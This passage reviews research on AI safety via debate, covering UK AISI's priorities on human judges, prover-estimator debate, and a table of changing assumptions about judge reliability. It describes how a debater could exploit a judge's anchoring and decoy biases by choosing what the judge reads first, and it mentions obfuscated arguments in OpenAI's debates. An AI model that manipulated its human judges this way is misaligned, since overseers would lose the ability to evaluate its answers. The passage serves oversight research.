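In August 2025, UK AISI asked for research on human judges as part of its Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million that awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million that year. UK AISI's list of priorities in this field, *Cognitive Science*, begins with systematic human error and credits the 2019 paper by Irving and Askell for many of its questions.

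Several questions are nearly the same as in 2019, such as whether raters should vote, discuss their views or take more time. Others arise because AI systems are now capable. UK AISI wants to know whether people ignore an AI assistant's help or follow it without question, and whether they ask a stronger model useful questions. It also asks whether people can learn to divide their time well, since it is best to decide quickly on very hard questions as well as very easy ones. People can sometimes recognize a trustworthy human expert by tone or confidence without understanding the subject, so researchers could look for similar signs in AI models.

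The list also includes specific experiments on debate. UK AISI wants researchers to test whether the benefit OpenAI's team saw in cross-examination appears in a proper experiment, since Michael and colleagues did not use cross-examination. It also asks for a test of prover-estimator debate with human participants, which nobody had done by then. Experiments with AI debaters had not tested it either, because they had used protocols similar to the original one instead of the newer ones based on probabilities. Finally, UK AISI suggests measuring stability directly, by making small changes to a protocol's inputs and observing whether the result changes.

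Testing prover-estimator debate with people would shift the difficulty from the judge to one of the debaters. The judge would only have to decide the last claim, but the person playing Bob, the estimator, would have to give consistent probabilities for several related claims at once. If honest Bobs lost, experimenters would have to find out whether the protocol was flawed or the players were poor at estimating probabilities.

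In *AI alignment is a human problem* (May 2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argued that such research is needed beyond debate. Developers depend on human judgments at every stage, from selecting training data to supervising finished systems, but in their view the psychology of these judgments is "strikingly under-examined". They name five bottlenecks: biased judgments that change with the context, values that differ between people, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check an answer.

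Debate addresses the last of these most directly, and the work on query costs addresses limited attention. Differences in values fit the theory poorly, because an oracle has one answer, or one fixed probability of each answer, while people who disagree about what is fair don't act as a single judge. The safety case avoids this problem by leaving out questions of value.

Some of the same researchers also proposed a half-day workshop for cognitive scientists. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point to well-known distortions in how people compare options. For example, an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, and a number mentioned earlier can influence an estimate. A debater that chooses what the judge reads first could exploit both effects. Researchers have rarely looked for them in judgments of long written answers.

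### From the first version of each assumption to the latest

| Assumption | How researchers first put it | Experiments that bore on it | How researchers put it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge can check the final step | 2018: a person can follow one small inference in an unfamiliar subject | In Khan and colleagues' survey, 81% of judges relied mostly on quotes; laypeople judged code in two small pilots | One human check may settle a debate; lack of expertise is a bottleneck |
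| The judge's mistakes follow no pattern | 2018: the judge in the theorem makes no mistakes | Parrish's judges favoured longer arguments; judges in Carro and colleagues' study shared misconceptions | Systematic error must stay below a limit that nobody has yet determined |
| The judge gives up a bias when a debater exposes it | 2019: debate helps judges above a threshold and harms those below it | Judges with mistaken beliefs improved on average, but most of Carro's still chose the wrong answer | Buhl and colleagues choose questions where they expect less bias |
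| The honest debater can find the flaw | 2018: debaters have unlimited computing power | OpenAI's physics debates led to obfuscated arguments | The honest side needs a stable argument, and Bob only estimates probabilities |
| Words keep their meaning during a debate | Not stated in 2018 | The iceberg debate at OpenAI | Cross-examination prevents the trick; prover-estimator debate does not |
| Several judges are better than one | 2018: a majority vote could reduce errors | Voting helped Carro's judges slightly after a debate; discussion did not | Juries need members who make different mistakes |

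Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, still cites the threshold from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* alongside the later experiments. Neither that plan nor the safety case gives a value for the threshold.

### Changes that came from experiments and changes that came from theory

Human experiments have influenced the theory most clearly through the work on obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) cite OpenAI's debates as evidence that obfuscation is more than a theoretical concern, and conclude that trained debaters would probably arrive at it in some settings. Those debates have no accuracy figures, so they are limited support for that conclusion. The paper cites the later story debates only briefly, as positive signs for debate, and bases no assumption about the judge on them.

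Buhl and colleagues cite more of the experiments. They take the story debates of 2023 and 2024 as evidence that debate helps when debaters have information the judge lacks, and other studies, including Parrish's, as evidence that this benefit has not carried over to tasks with a smaller information gap. They also say that experiments with people revealed obstacles such as obfuscated arguments. Their argument requires a limit on systematic error, which they do not derive from any of these results, and they propose trial debates to find out whether people meet it. The Alignment Project's priorities follow most directly from the experiments, because UK AISI names particular studies and asks researchers to repeat or extend them.

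Other changes came from theory. The 2023 protocol addressed the mathematical objection that the honest debater in the original game had too much to compute. The 2026 result on the number of bits queried came from the study of circuits and proofs, and does not rest on any measurement of how long people take to judge. The rule that lets Bob overrule the judge also began as a theoretical idea, although UK AISI wants the assumption behind it to be testable by experiment.
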